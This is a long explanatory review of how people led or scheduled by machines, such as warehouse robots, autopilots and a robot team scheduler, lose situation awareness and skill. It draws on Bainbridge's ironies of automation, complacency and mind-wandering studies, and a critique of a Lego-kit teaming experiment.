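# Loss of situation awareness and skill when machines lead human teammates

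## What it means for a machine to lead, and what people may lose

A leading machine is a robot or program that decides which tasks a team does, who does them or in what order, or that steers its partner's moves. Some warehouses already use them. The logistics company DHL has robots that direct workers to the next item, and the automation company 6 River Systems offers "system-directed picking", in which robots guide workers through their tasks. In both cases, as Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Human Leading or Following Preferences*, the robot does the planning and the person picks up the items. 6 River Systems says that workers who set their own pace are slower. But an order-picking study cited in the same paper found that people got more done when they led the robot, though they made fewer mistakes when they followed it.

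Even when the team benefits, a person led by a machine carries out a plan that the machine made. That person may know less about the state of the task, lose skills, or learn the work more slowly. These problems may go unnoticed while the machine works, but they matter at a takeover, when control passes from the machine to the person, either as planned or because the machine has failed. Psychologists and engineers have worried about takeovers for decades, mostly in cockpits and industrial control rooms, and much of what they know about people led by machines comes from those settings. The findings apply only loosely, because a pilot supervises the autopilot and can switch it off, while a warehouse picker takes directions from the robot.

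### Four ways of leading

A machine can lead by assigning tasks or by deciding their order, and it often does both. The robot that Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues built, for example, allocates the remaining tasks between itself and its human partner and then schedules them, repeating this at each decision step. Assigning and ordering are worth distinguishing because a worker who gets a whole batch of jobs and chooses the order has to keep the batch in mind, while a worker who gets one instruction at a time does not.

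Leadership can also move back and forth within a single job. In the same system, which 48 people tried, the person could choose tasks and assign some to the robot. The robot tracked how much each partner wanted to lead and how well they were performing. It took the lead back when performance dropped, even if the person wanted to keep it.

A robot can lead without giving instructions. It might turn a bracket the right way round before setting it down in front of its partner, or reach for the left-hand bolt so that only the right-hand one remains. Either action steers the person's next move, and the person may not notice that there was a choice to make.

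In the last arrangement, shared control, human and machine inputs combine into one action, as when a car adds its own force to the steering wheel to hold the lane. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) describes possible future assistants that gently nudge a surgeon's tools towards the proper location. Because the person's hand never stops moving, it is hard for anyone, including that person, to tell how much the machine contributed to a good result.

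### What passes to the machine

Researchers usually describe automation using a framework that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. It divides a system's work into four functions: sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different level. The scale for deciding has ten levels. At the lowest, the computer offers no help. About halfway up, it proposes one option and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest, it decides and acts without regard to the person. Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean how much of the four functions the machine performs overall.

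A warehouse robot like the one described above scores high on deciding and low on acting, because people still lift the goods. An autopilot holding a course that the pilot chose is closer to the reverse. Assigning and ordering both automate deciding, and usually some sensing and interpreting too, because a planner has to track which jobs are finished. Whether the person also sees that information depends on the display. Shared control automates part of the acting, along with whatever judgement the machine needs about where the hand should go. Steering through behaviour fits the scheme badly, because the four functions do not specify whose movements a decision governs. The robot moves only its own arm, but it partly decides how someone else moves theirs.

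The scheme also has critics within human factors. In a reply to David Kaber, a researcher in that field, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions often fail to match real-life observations. The four functions are best treated as a vocabulary for describing what a machine does, and experiments are needed to find out how people respond.

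*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how language models divide control when they are in charge of it. A model and a person each had a figure in the same small maze and were asked to get either one to the exit in as few turns as possible. Each turn, the model either moved its own figure or gave the person the move, with or without a recommended direction. Three of the four models, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, Cohere's Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B, came out in 2026. The fourth, Cohere's Command R, was older and much weaker, and finished only 22% of the mazes when it played alone.

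The three newer models nearly always took the first move when their own route was shorter or the routes were equal. When the person's route was shorter, they gave the person the first move in 77.5% to 82.5% of games. Command R showed no such pattern. But no model opened any of the 480 games by giving the person a move without also recommending a direction, and such moves were absent or nearly absent over whole games.

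This is weaker evidence that machines are controlling toward people than it may seem. The model saw the whole maze while the person saw only the area around their own figure, so advice made sense, and the prompt did not say that the model's "teammate" was human. The players were four of the paper's authors, so Li and colleagues treat the results as descriptive. Nobody measured what the players knew or learned. The maze does clearly show how little control a person can have when a machine leads, since a player could ignore a recommended direction but could not claim a turn. Teams led by Command R reached the exit in 17.5% to 45% of games, depending on the starting positions, although every team included a competent human.

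### Three different losses

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on in a task. Most researchers follow the engineer Mica Endsley in dividing it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means for one's goals, and anticipating what will happen next. Suppose a robot fetches parts and a person assembles them into pumps, much like the tasks researchers have used to test robot scheduling. The assembler perceives that the tray holds four bolts and no gasket. She understands that she cannot close the housing without the gasket. She anticipates that the robot, which has just left to collect parts for the next pump, will return with the wrong parts and that the bench will stand idle. An assembler who only follows the robot's instructions can do much of the work using the first level alone, and may not discover the problem until the instruction to fit the gasket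 arrives.

Losing track in this way takes minutes, and a person who gets time to look around may recover. Losing track is one source of the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty people have in taking over a task that automation has been performing.

Skill decay is a slower loss, in which an ability the person already had declines over months or years from lack of use. It can happen even when people keep doing the job. Macnamara and colleagues point out that a surgeon may operate as often as ever while an AI assistant chooses the technique or finds the anatomical landmarks, so that only those parts of the skill go unused. Because the operations still succeed, the surgeon has little reason to suspect the decline.

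People who are new to a task have no such skill to lose, but they risk learning less than they would have from the same practice without the machine. Macnamara and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment in which learners are randomly assigned to practise with or without a good AI assistant. The assisted group will probably improve faster and perform better while it has the assistant. If it does worse than the other group once the assistant is removed, its earlier scores measured learner and machine together, and the learners' own ability can be measured only by testing them without the machine.

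In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) calls the loss of an existing capability "deskilling" and the failure to form one "never-skilling". Greengrass also describes "mis-skilling", in which a clinician absorbs the machine's errors or biases and keeps reasoning with them. Mis-skilling is easy to overlook because a test of how much someone has learned may not reveal that some of it is wrong.

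Loss of situation awareness, skill decay and slowed learning are different phenomena, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. Suppose students follow a robot's schedule for an hour and then answer questions about the task badly. They have lost track of the task or never understood what was happening in it, but their skill has not decayed, because they had none at the start and an hour is too short for decay. To show decay, a researcher needs people who were once good at the task, a measure of how good they were, and a long enough period of disuse. To show slowed learning, the researcher needs a comparison group that practised for the same time without the machine. Comparing one group before and after is not enough, because assisted learners can improve a great deal and still learn less than they would have alone.

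Complacency, which means checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants, is also a separate problem. Macnamara and colleagues note that it disappears once the automation is gone, since there is nothing left to check. A loss of skill becomes visible at that point. Lost awareness and lost skill also need different remedies, since a better display may help an operator who has lost track of a process but will do little for one who has lost their timing.

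The losses can worsen each other. Understanding a display takes knowledge, so someone whose knowledge has faded will probably have poorer situation awareness too, which is a reason to measure both.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why these losses arise together, and why they arise where they do the most harm. It discusses operators, mainly in process plants but with some examples from the flight deck, who were supposed to watch an automatic system and take over when it failed.

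Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", which in practice are monitoring the machine and dealing with abnormal conditions. Abnormal conditions are hard to handle because something is probably wrong with the process and it may need unusual actions, so the person who steps in ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

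Automation tends to weaken both. Manual skill deteriorates without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become a beginner again. They have to wait to see what each action does, and when the readings look odd, they cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction. Making up for clumsy corrections adds to their workload.

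Knowledge of the process suffers in a similar way. People recall most easily what they use often, and Bainbridge holds that such knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. In the terms used above, the older operators face skill decay and their successors face slowed learning.

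People may also lose their knowledge of the plant's present state. An operator running the process knows its readings and also remembers, for later use, the results of predictions and decisions already made about it. This knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry acts on minimal information.

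Bainbridge thinks the operator cannot keep up simply by watching closely, because people cannot sustain attention for long on a display where very little happens. The company also installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

Perhaps the final irony, she writes, is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people. Their operators get the least practice on the job, while operators in a plant with frequent alarms get plenty.

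Bainbridge states several limits to her argument. If a process can shut itself down simply and cheaply, it should do so, and the operator's rustiness matters much less. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic, because even an operator with an up-to-date picture of the plant could not act in time. The problem remains for systems between these two cases, such as an aircraft in flight, which someone has to stabilise because it cannot just be turned off. Her paper contains no experiment of its own. Some premises rest on studies she cites and others on common knowledge among people who worked in industrial plants, and she does not estimate the size of any of the effects.

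Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Case studies can show that a problem persists, though not how common it is. More recently, *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of workplace hazards from AI, likewise warned that workers who have little control over the process they serve may see their skills narrow and may be unready to step in when the AI fails.

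Bainbridge's operators mostly watched, though, whereas a teammate led by a machine still carries out tasks. The picker still walks and lifts, and the assembler still fits gaskets, so her premise about manual skill applies to them only weakly, except where a machine shares the controls. They stop practising the planning, which means judging which job matters most, who should do it and what can wait. Bainbridge's short passage on people who act on a computer's advice fits their situation better than anything she writes about monitoring. She says that such people's reactions will be slower and less integrated than if they had generated the sequence of actions themselves, and that they get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She cites no experiment for either claim.

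## Why people who follow or monitor lose track of a task

A picker who follows a robot and a pilot who watches an autopilot can lose track of what is happening for several reasons. One is that neither made the plan. Memory researchers tested a related idea with lists of words five years before Bainbridge wrote about people who act on a computer's advice.

### Reading a plan instead of making one

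In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) tested whether people remember a word better if they produce it than if they read it. In their first experiment, 24 students worked through 100 cards. Half saw complete pairs of words, such as "rapid" and "fast". The others saw "rapid" and the letter f, and knew that the missing word was a synonym. The clues were specific enough that both groups said almost exactly the same words aloud. On a recognition test immediately afterwards, the students who had produced the words recognized more of them and were more confident in their choices. A second experiment found the same advantage in students who did not know they would be tested.

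Another of their experiments bears more closely on people who follow a machine, because it tested memory for the clue words as well as the answers. Students recognised answers they had produced more often than answers they had read, by about 17 percentage points, but producing the answer did not improve their memory of the clue. If plans work the same way, an assembler who sets her own order of jobs will remember that order better than one who reads it off a screen, but may remember the parts list no better.

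The effect is well established for words. *The generation effect* (2007), a meta-analysis of 86 studies by Bertsch and colleagues, found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who produced the material would outscore roughly two-thirds of those who read it.

It is less clear how far the generation effect extends to a day's work. In *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020) analysed 310 experiments and found that the size of the effect depends on how tightly the task limits what a person can produce. Some earlier work had found larger benefits with looser limits. Planning a shift is a far looser task than completing a word from the cue "rapid" and the letter f, so the advantage of planning might be larger than the word studies suggest.

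One theory holds that people who both read and produce words in one session give more attention to the words they produce, at the expense of the words they read. Several experiments found no memory advantage for produced words when each person only read or only produced them, although Slamecka and Graf's first experiment did find one. If the theory is right, a worker who follows a robot all day may lose track of less than a worker who plans half of the jobs and follows the robot's orders for the rest, because the second worker would neglect the jobs the robot planned.

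Unlike a word, a plan also has reasons behind it. Someone who makes a schedule has usually considered and rejected others, and can go back to one of them when the first choice fails. A finished instruction from a robot includes neither the reasons nor the rejected schedules.

### Acting and finding out what happened

People who carry out their own plans also learn whether those plans were good. *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014) describes a choice airline pilots make when descending to an airport. The aircraft has to cross a certain point at 16,000 feet. A pilot using less automation estimates where to begin the descent, perhaps 75 nautical miles out, and then has to watch the altitude because the estimate may be off. A pilot using more automation lets the flight computer calculate the starting point and begin the descent. That pilot is still supposed to watch, but is not testing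 their own estimate, so they learn nothing about their judgement if the descent starts late.

It is hard to measure how much this feedback contributes, because a machine that takes over a task removes the planning, the action and the result together. *Thoughts in Flight* briefly mentions two earlier studies by Casner that offer a hint. In the first, awareness tests showed that pilots using satellite navigation and moving maps might not know where they were. In the follow-up, the problem went away when pilots talked to each other, even cursorily, about their position and route, without taking back the navigating. They seem to have needed a reason to use the information in front of them.

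Short spells without control may also do little harm. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 young adults three tasks at once on a simulated flight display: keeping a target centred with a joystick, watching four meters for faults, and moving fuel between tanks. For 18 of them, a computer repeatedly took over one task for ten minutes and then gave it back. While the computer had the task, they noticed only between a quarter and a half of the small irregularities the experimenters planted in its work. Yet after getting the task back, they performed about as well as before.

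Groups of six are too small to rule out a moderate negative effect, and these tasks were easy to resume because a person who picks up a joystick can see at once where the target is. But someone who takes over a half-finished assembly schedule needs to know which jobs the robot has done, which it has postponed and why, and much of that may not be visible on the bench.

### Attention to a machine that never changes

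The best-known experiment on complacency used the same flight simulation. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in total. The group's 1992 report describes in detail what appears to be the main one. Participants did the joystick and fuel tasks by hand while a computer monitored the meters. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key.

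For one group, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block: 14 of the 16 for half of these people and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

Both groups had been good at spotting faults by hand during practice, and they did not differ significantly in the first block. After that, people with the changeable computer were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. People with the constant computer stayed at a low level and did significantly worse than the other group in every later block. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

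Within the constant group, people whose computer missed seven faults in every block did no better than people whose computer missed two, so the results do not quite support the conclusion that reliable machines make people careless. Over the first ten blocks, people with the less reliable computer had 70 failures to learn from, compared with 20 for the others, but they detected no larger a share. People paid about as little attention to a computer that missed nearly half of the faults as to the better one, provided that its performance stayed constant. The researchers had predicted that consistency would have this effect, based on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an early impression of a device and stop revising it if the device keeps behaving the same way. With so few people in each condition, the study could still have missed a modest effect of reliability.

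Workload also affected monitoring in the 1993 paper. People detected faults very efficiently when watching the meters was their only task, whether or not the computer's reliability changed. Their attention drifted only when they had other work to do. A teammate led by a machine nearly always has other work, and so resembles the participants with three tasks more than an operator who only watches a panel.

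### Wandering minds

People's minds can also wander when no other task takes their attention. In *Thoughts in Flight*, 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew an arrival into New York in a simulator. Every two minutes an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else to do with the flight, or something unrelated, such as dinner. Their minds wandered more when the flight was going well. Unrelated thoughts made up 21% of answers when pilots were on course to meet their altitude and speed targets and 7% when they were about to miss one. The amount of automation made little difference to these thoughts. They made up 18% of answers with more automation and 21% with less.

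The same researchers then studied pilots whose job is to monitor. Airlines created this role after a 1972 crash in which the crew, preoccupied with a burned-out indicator bulb, did not notice their aircraft descending into the Everglades. One pilot now flies while the other monitors and calls out altitudes. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) had 16 experienced pilots monitor in a simulator. The pilots missed 25% of their altitude callouts, and only one made all nine. When the experimenter asked what they were thinking about, they reported off-task thoughts 36% of the time.

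Boredom does not explain this very well. The pilots' minds wandered as much early in a flight segment as late in it, and their callouts did not get worse with time, though the segments lasted only about 15 minutes. Whether the colleague flew by hand or used the highest level of automation also made no significant difference.

Each participant took a turn as the pilot monitoring and as the pilot flying. At the highest level of automation, both pilots mostly watched the same machine and spent similar amounts of time operating equipment or talking, yet off-task thoughts accounted for 41% of answers from pilots who were monitoring and 21% from pilots who were flying. Casner and Schooler suggest that the monitoring role itself may make people feel less involved. A person who takes directions from a robot does more with their hands than a monitoring pilot, but may similarly feel that the job belongs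 to someone else.

The evidence is mixed on whether wandering thoughts caused the missed callouts. During arrivals, when another callout was always coming up, pilots who reported off-task thoughts shortly after a callout had made 68% of those callouts, compared with 91% for pilots whose thoughts were on the flight. During approaches, which had natural breaks, the pattern reversed, apparently because pilots saved their daydreaming for the breaks. Thoughts reported just before a callout did not predict whether pilots would make it. *Complacency*, an article from the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes French researchers whose review concluded that the causal link between mind wandering and the out-of-the-loop problem "remains to be demonstrated".

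Interruptions impaired monitoring at least as much. Pilots who were talking or operating equipment when a callout was due made it only 42% of the time, compared with 82% for pilots who were free to watch. So giving a monitor more to do won't solve the problem by itself. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. If so, a job that depends on it will eventually go wrong, however conscientious the person is.

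### Machines whose intentions are hidden

A person can pay close attention and still not know what the machine is about to do. The assembler from the pump example may watch the robot leave the bench without knowing whether it has gone for the gasket or for the next pump's parts. She can see what the robot does but not its plan, and a robot that recalculates its schedule after every job may have changed that plan since she last worked it out. With a human partner, she could guess from what she would do in their place, but a planner may order the jobs by criteria that she would not think of.

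Not knowing what the automation is doing also takes up attention. *Thoughts in Flight* cites studies and accident reports in which this concern became the focus of pilots' thinking. Its own results are consistent with this, since thoughts about the task at hand rose from 26% to 50% of answers when pilots were about to miss a target. But the question pilots answered did not distinguish between puzzling over the automation and working hard to save the descent. Trying harder doesn't help much when people can't see what the machine is going to do, so designers have tried to make machines more transparent.

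### When handing over work helps

By contrast, the usual argument for automation is that a person with less to do has more attention left for everything else, and may therefore understand the overall situation better.

Some evidence supports this too. In the 1992 experiment with three tasks, people did better on the joystick task when the computer handled the meters or the fuel, and they spotted meter faults faster when it handled one of the other tasks. The benefit shrank with practice. Among the Boeing 747 pilots, thoughts about the wider flight, such as planning ahead, made up 56% of answers with more automation and 29% with less.

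The pilots' figures look better than they are. Pilots chose how much automation to use, and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower level, so the two sets of answers may reflect different moments in the flight. Thoughts about the wider flight also included planning what to type into the flight computer later, which is work the automation itself creates. The researchers also did not test what the pilots knew.

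Both mechanisms are probably real, and which one dominates should depend on what the person did before. Handing over work should help someone who was overloaded, provided they know what else needs attention and can see it. For example, an experienced picker who no longer has to work out a route may notice that an aisle is filling up with pallets. Handing over work should hurt when that work was the person's main source of understanding, as scheduling is for someone who coordinates a bench. A new worker may gain little either way, because they do not yet know what to look at.

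The freed attention also tends to go to tasks other than the one a person would have to take over. In the 1992 experiment, people performed better on the tasks they kept but missed half or more of the irregularities in the task they had given up. This arrangement can benefit a team while the machine works, but if the machine fails, the person needs to know about the task it was doing.

### How much checking is enough?

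Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to treating missed failures as a sign that something is wrong with the person's attention. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they write that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Part of their objection is that checks take time, so someone who rarely checks a machine that rarely fails may be following the best available policy, even though they will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have checked and then show that they checked less.

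Suppose the assembler needs 10 seconds to check that a tray holds the right parts, and loses 1,000 seconds taking the pump apart if she builds it from a wrong tray. Checking saves time on average if the chance of a wrong tray is greater than 10 divided by 1,000, or 1%. If the robot gets one tray in 50 wrong, skipping the check loses her an average of 20 seconds per tray, so she should check every one. If it gets one in 500 wrong, skipping loses her an average of 2 seconds, so she should never check. An experimenter who counted detected failures would then give her a score of zero, even though skipping the check was the right choice every time.

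Never checking stops being sensible if faults persist. Suppose that the robot's parts list occasionally slips, and that every tray is then wrong until somebody notices. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *d* the cost of each spoiled pump, and *p* the small chance that a fault begins with any given tray. If the assembler checks one tray in every *n*, her average cost per pump is about:

*c*/*n* + *pd*(*n* − 1)/2

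The first term is the time she spends checking. The second is the expected loss from pumps she builds between the start of a fault and the next check. The total is lowest when *n* is about √(2*c*/*pd*). With the same *c* and *d* as before and a fault starting once in 5,000 trays, she should check every tenth tray. On average, a fault will then spoil four or five pumps before she finds it.

If the robot were a hundred times more reliable, the best policy would be to check one in every hundred trays, and a fault would spoil about 50 pumps before she found it. Her total losses would be much smaller because faults would be rare. But each failure would run for longer, and she would be further out of touch with the work when she discovered it. She could therefore act rationally and still end up in the position that worried Bainbridge.

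It is hard to say whether the people in the complacency experiment checked too little by this standard. The experimenters had told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, and any fault they missed corrected itself after ten seconds, so ignoring the meters was not obviously a mistake. But people with the changeable computer caught many more faults and did no worse on the other two tasks. The constant group could apparently have checked more often with little harm to those tasks, which supports the original interpretation.

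*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts the calculation for a flight simulation of this kind and applies it to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently, but they improved over time. The paper argues that this improvement does not fit with complacency as the cause of their poor monitoring. In its model, the best rate of checking was the same whatever the automation's reliability, whereas in the pump example it depends heavily on reliability. A standard of optimal checking therefore has to be based on the particular task, including how serious a missed failure would be.

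Recording where people look would be a better way to measure how often they check than inferring it from the failures they miss. The record would still be incomplete, because research cited by Casner and Schooler shows that people often look at something without taking it in when their mind is on another task, such as a conversation.

In the pump example, a check also counts as useful only if it finds a fault. But even when the assembler finds nothing wrong, she learns which pump the robot is supplying and how far ahead it is, and she will need to know both if she has to take over. If takeovers matter, she should check more often than the formula suggests. She has little reason to do so if her employer measures only how many pumps she finishes.

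## What people knew when a robot scheduled their team

A worker can finish every job on time without knowing what the rest of the team is doing, so output is a poor measure of awareness. Researchers generally have to ask people what they know, and the results depend partly on when and how they ask. The most direct evidence about people scheduled by a robot comes from a small 2017 experiment in which students assembled Lego kits alongside a robot until an experimenter stopped the work and questioned them.

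### Asking people what they know

The experiment's method came from aviation. Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, for pilots in flight simulators. The experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the displays and asks questions that have right and wrong answers. A pilot might have to give the aircraft's altitude, judge whether there is enough fuel to reach the airport, and predict which nearby aircraft will come too close. These questions test perceiving, understanding and anticipating, in that order. The experimenter then resumes the simulation and may freeze it several more times.

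SAGAT freezes the task, which disrupts it, and people may perform worse when they resume. Because the displays are blank, SAGAT also tests memory, and people can forget later answers while they work through earlier questions. A more basic objection is that people do not need to remember what they can look up. An operator who could find a reading in one second scores no better on a blank screen than one who would not know where to look.

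The Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, avoids this objection. As *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* explains, the experimenter asks questions while the activity continues. The displays stay visible, so speed matters as well as accuracy, because someone who knows where to look will answer sooner. But answering adds to the person's work, and a question about fuel may remind a pilot to check it.

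In the third method, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they had to give, and how well they understood what was going on. The score is the understanding rating minus the amount by which the attention demanded exceeded the attention available. SART takes little effort to run and doesn't interrupt the task. Its weakness is that people usually don't know when they have missed something.

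SAGAT has the best record of the three. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, reports that SAGAT detected the expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies. It did so in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended, with proper freezes, separate analysis of the questions and enough participants. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they count any expected differences that appeared by chance as successes and because journals are more likely to publish studies that find the expected result.

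Teams are harder to test than pilots because the knowledge is spread over several people and no one person needs all of it. In *Situation awareness measurement*, Salmon and colleagues reviewed the available methods for use in military command and control and wrote that no valid and reliable technique had yet emerged for that setting.

### Lego kits, a robot and an interruption

*Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 20 students aged 18 to 25. Each student worked with a human assistant, played by an experimenter, and a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms. The team had to fetch eight kits of Lego parts from an inspection station, check that each kit was complete, and build it. The student and the assistant could both fetch and build, but the robot could only fetch.

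Two kits were already at the build area, which left six fetching jobs and eight building jobs. The researchers added rules to imitate a factory. Two teammates could not use the same station at once, one kit had to come before another, and the team had to finish building each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. With these rules, a plan that looks sensible for one person can easily delay someone else.

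Each participant experienced one of three arrangements:

- **Manual:** the participant decided who would do each job.
- **Shared:** the participant chose their own jobs, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant.
- **Robot allocation:** the robot decided who would do each job.

In all three, the robot's scheduling program, called Tercio, put the jobs in order and sent text messages telling the teammates when to start. Everyone had three minutes to study the finished schedule before work began. Nobody told the participants there would be a test.

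After about 200 seconds, the experimenter stopped the work and handed over a questionnaire. The questions covered what each teammate was doing, which job each had just finished, which jobs each had completed, who would do the remaining ones, and who would take those over if the robot were no longer available. The session ended with the questionnaire, so the experimenter interrupted each person only once.

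To score an answer, the researchers counted the wrong jobs that the participant named for a teammate and the right jobs that the participant left out. If *R* is the set of jobs in the response and *C* is the correct set, the error score for one teammate is:

|*R* \ *C*| + |*C* \ *R*|

The first term counts jobs in the response that should not be there, and the second counts jobs missing from it. Adding up the scores for all three teammates gives the team score, in which zero is perfect. The paper works through this example:

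| Teammate | Correct jobs | Participant's answer | Wrongly named | Left out | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Fetch B, Build C1 | Fetch B, Build A | Build A | Build C1 | 2 |
| Assistant | Fetch C1, Build A | Fetch C1, Build D, Build G | Build D, Build G | Build A | 3 |
| Robot | None | Fetch E | Fetch E | None | 1 |

The total is 6. (The printed working for the robot has "Build A" where it should have "Fetch E", but the total is correct.) "Build A" counts twice, once because the participant claimed the job and once because they didn't credit the assistant with it. Someone who credited all 14 jobs to the wrong teammates would score 28, so the paper is wrong to give the worst possible score as 14, the number of jobs.

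### What the students knew

People made the most errors when the robot had allocated all the jobs:

| Average team error score | Robot allocation | Shared | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each teammate is doing now | 2.13 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Everything each teammate has completed | 7.88 | 6.67 | 3.38 |

Robot allocation differed significantly from the shared arrangement for current actions, and from manual allocation for completed jobs. No other differences between the three groups were significant on these two measures. Gombolay and colleagues also report no significant differences for the job each teammate had just finished or for the jobs still to come.

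An error score of about 2 on current actions corresponds to naming the wrong job for only one of three teammates. That is a noticeable lapse in a team this small, but hardly a complete loss of awareness.

The scores for completed jobs look worse. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of kits (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015, *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*), teams took between 520 and 582 seconds on average to do 16 jobs. At that pace, a team would have finished five or six jobs by the time the experimenter stopped the work. A participant who left the answer sheet blank would therefore have made five or six errors, fewer than the average of 7.88 under robot allocation. If this estimate is right, forgetting alone can't explain the errors. Participants must also have credited teammates with jobs those teammates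 had not done, perhaps because they confused the schedule they had studied with the work they had seen.

Participants also rated how well they knew what was going on. Those who had allocated all the jobs were more confident than either of the other groups about the team's current and past actions. The gap between the manual and robot-allocation groups is less certain, because its size depends on the statistical test. The shared group made the fewest errors about current actions but was less confident than the manual group. Confidence seems to have depended on how much people had decided, and only loosely on how much they knew.

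Another experiment in the same paper gives a further reason to distrust self-ratings. Eighteen people followed several robot-made schedules that all took about the same time. They agreed more strongly that the team had finished in the least possible time when the robot had kept them busy with jobs they liked. They seem to have judged the team's progress partly by how their own work was going.

### How far the result can be trusted

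The data support a narrower conclusion than Gombolay and colleagues' claim that awareness fell as the robot's authority over the schedule rose. People did worst on average on both questions when the robot allocated the work, but awareness did not fall steadily. People who shared the decisions did slightly better on current actions than people who made all of them, but almost as badly on completed jobs as people who made none. Sharing the decisions may preserve some kinds of knowledge and not others, or the groups may have been too small to show a regular pattern.

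Each group had only six to eight people, and the printed statistics are inconsistent about the total, implying 20 people in one test and 21 in another. With groups this small, two averages must differ by about 1.4 standard deviations to pass the strict threshold the researchers set for completed jobs, and the observed difference was about that large. Experiments that can detect only very large effects tend to overestimate the effects they find, so the true difference is probably smaller than the observed gap between 7.88 and 3.38.

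A single freeze makes this worse. Each person's score depended on what happened to be going on at around 200 seconds, and *Measuring Situation Awareness* lists having only one or two freezes as something that makes SAGAT less sensitive. The researchers had a good reason to stop only once, because after a first questionnaire participants would have known what to memorise for the next.

The manual group may also have spent much longer thinking about the schedule. In the 2015 experiment, people took an average of 315 seconds to allocate all the jobs and 108 seconds to choose their own, while the robot took 30 seconds. If the 2017 participants worked at similar speeds, the manual group had spent over eight minutes on the schedule by the end of the three-minute review, compared with three minutes for people who had received it from the robot. The researchers chose three minutes because allocating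 had taken about that long in earlier work, but they gave the review to everyone, so it did not remove this difference.

People may have remembered the plan because they had produced it, as they do with words in experiments on the generation effect. If so, they would need a real part in the planning to keep the benefit. If they remembered it because they had looked at it for longer, a robot could keep making the schedule and its teammates could spend more time reading it. An experiment could test which explanation is right by giving some people a finished schedule and as much time to study it as others took to make one.

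The groups also had different schedules to remember. In the 2015 experiment, people who had a say gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot would have given them, and their teams were slower. A slower team has completed fewer jobs after 200 seconds, so there is less to get wrong. This effect is probably small, because the slowest arrangement took only about 12% longer than the fastest to assemble the kits.

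Choosing their own jobs may also change how much people need to watch others. Gombolay, Huang and Shah (2015) report in *Coordination of Human-Robot Teaming with Human Task Preferences* that, in their earlier work, people who controlled only their own jobs tended to separate their work from the rest of the team's, while people who allocated everyone's jobs were more willing to take on work that depended on a teammate finishing first. This might explain why the shared group knew so little about what the team had completed, but not why it knew so much about what everyone was doing at that moment.

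The measured effect is probably smaller than the real one, because even the manual group was partly following a machine. In every condition, the robot decided the order of the jobs and told people when to start. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of losing the decision about what order to work in.

The results are least informative about the situation that matters most, when people have to take over from the robot. The questionnaire included a question about who would do the remaining work if the robot were gone, but the paper gives no scores for the answers. They would have been difficult to mark, since there are many ways to redistribute the jobs and no obvious reason to call one of them correct. No one had to take over during the study, and a participant who had misremembered half of the completed jobs might still have coped well by looking at the benches.

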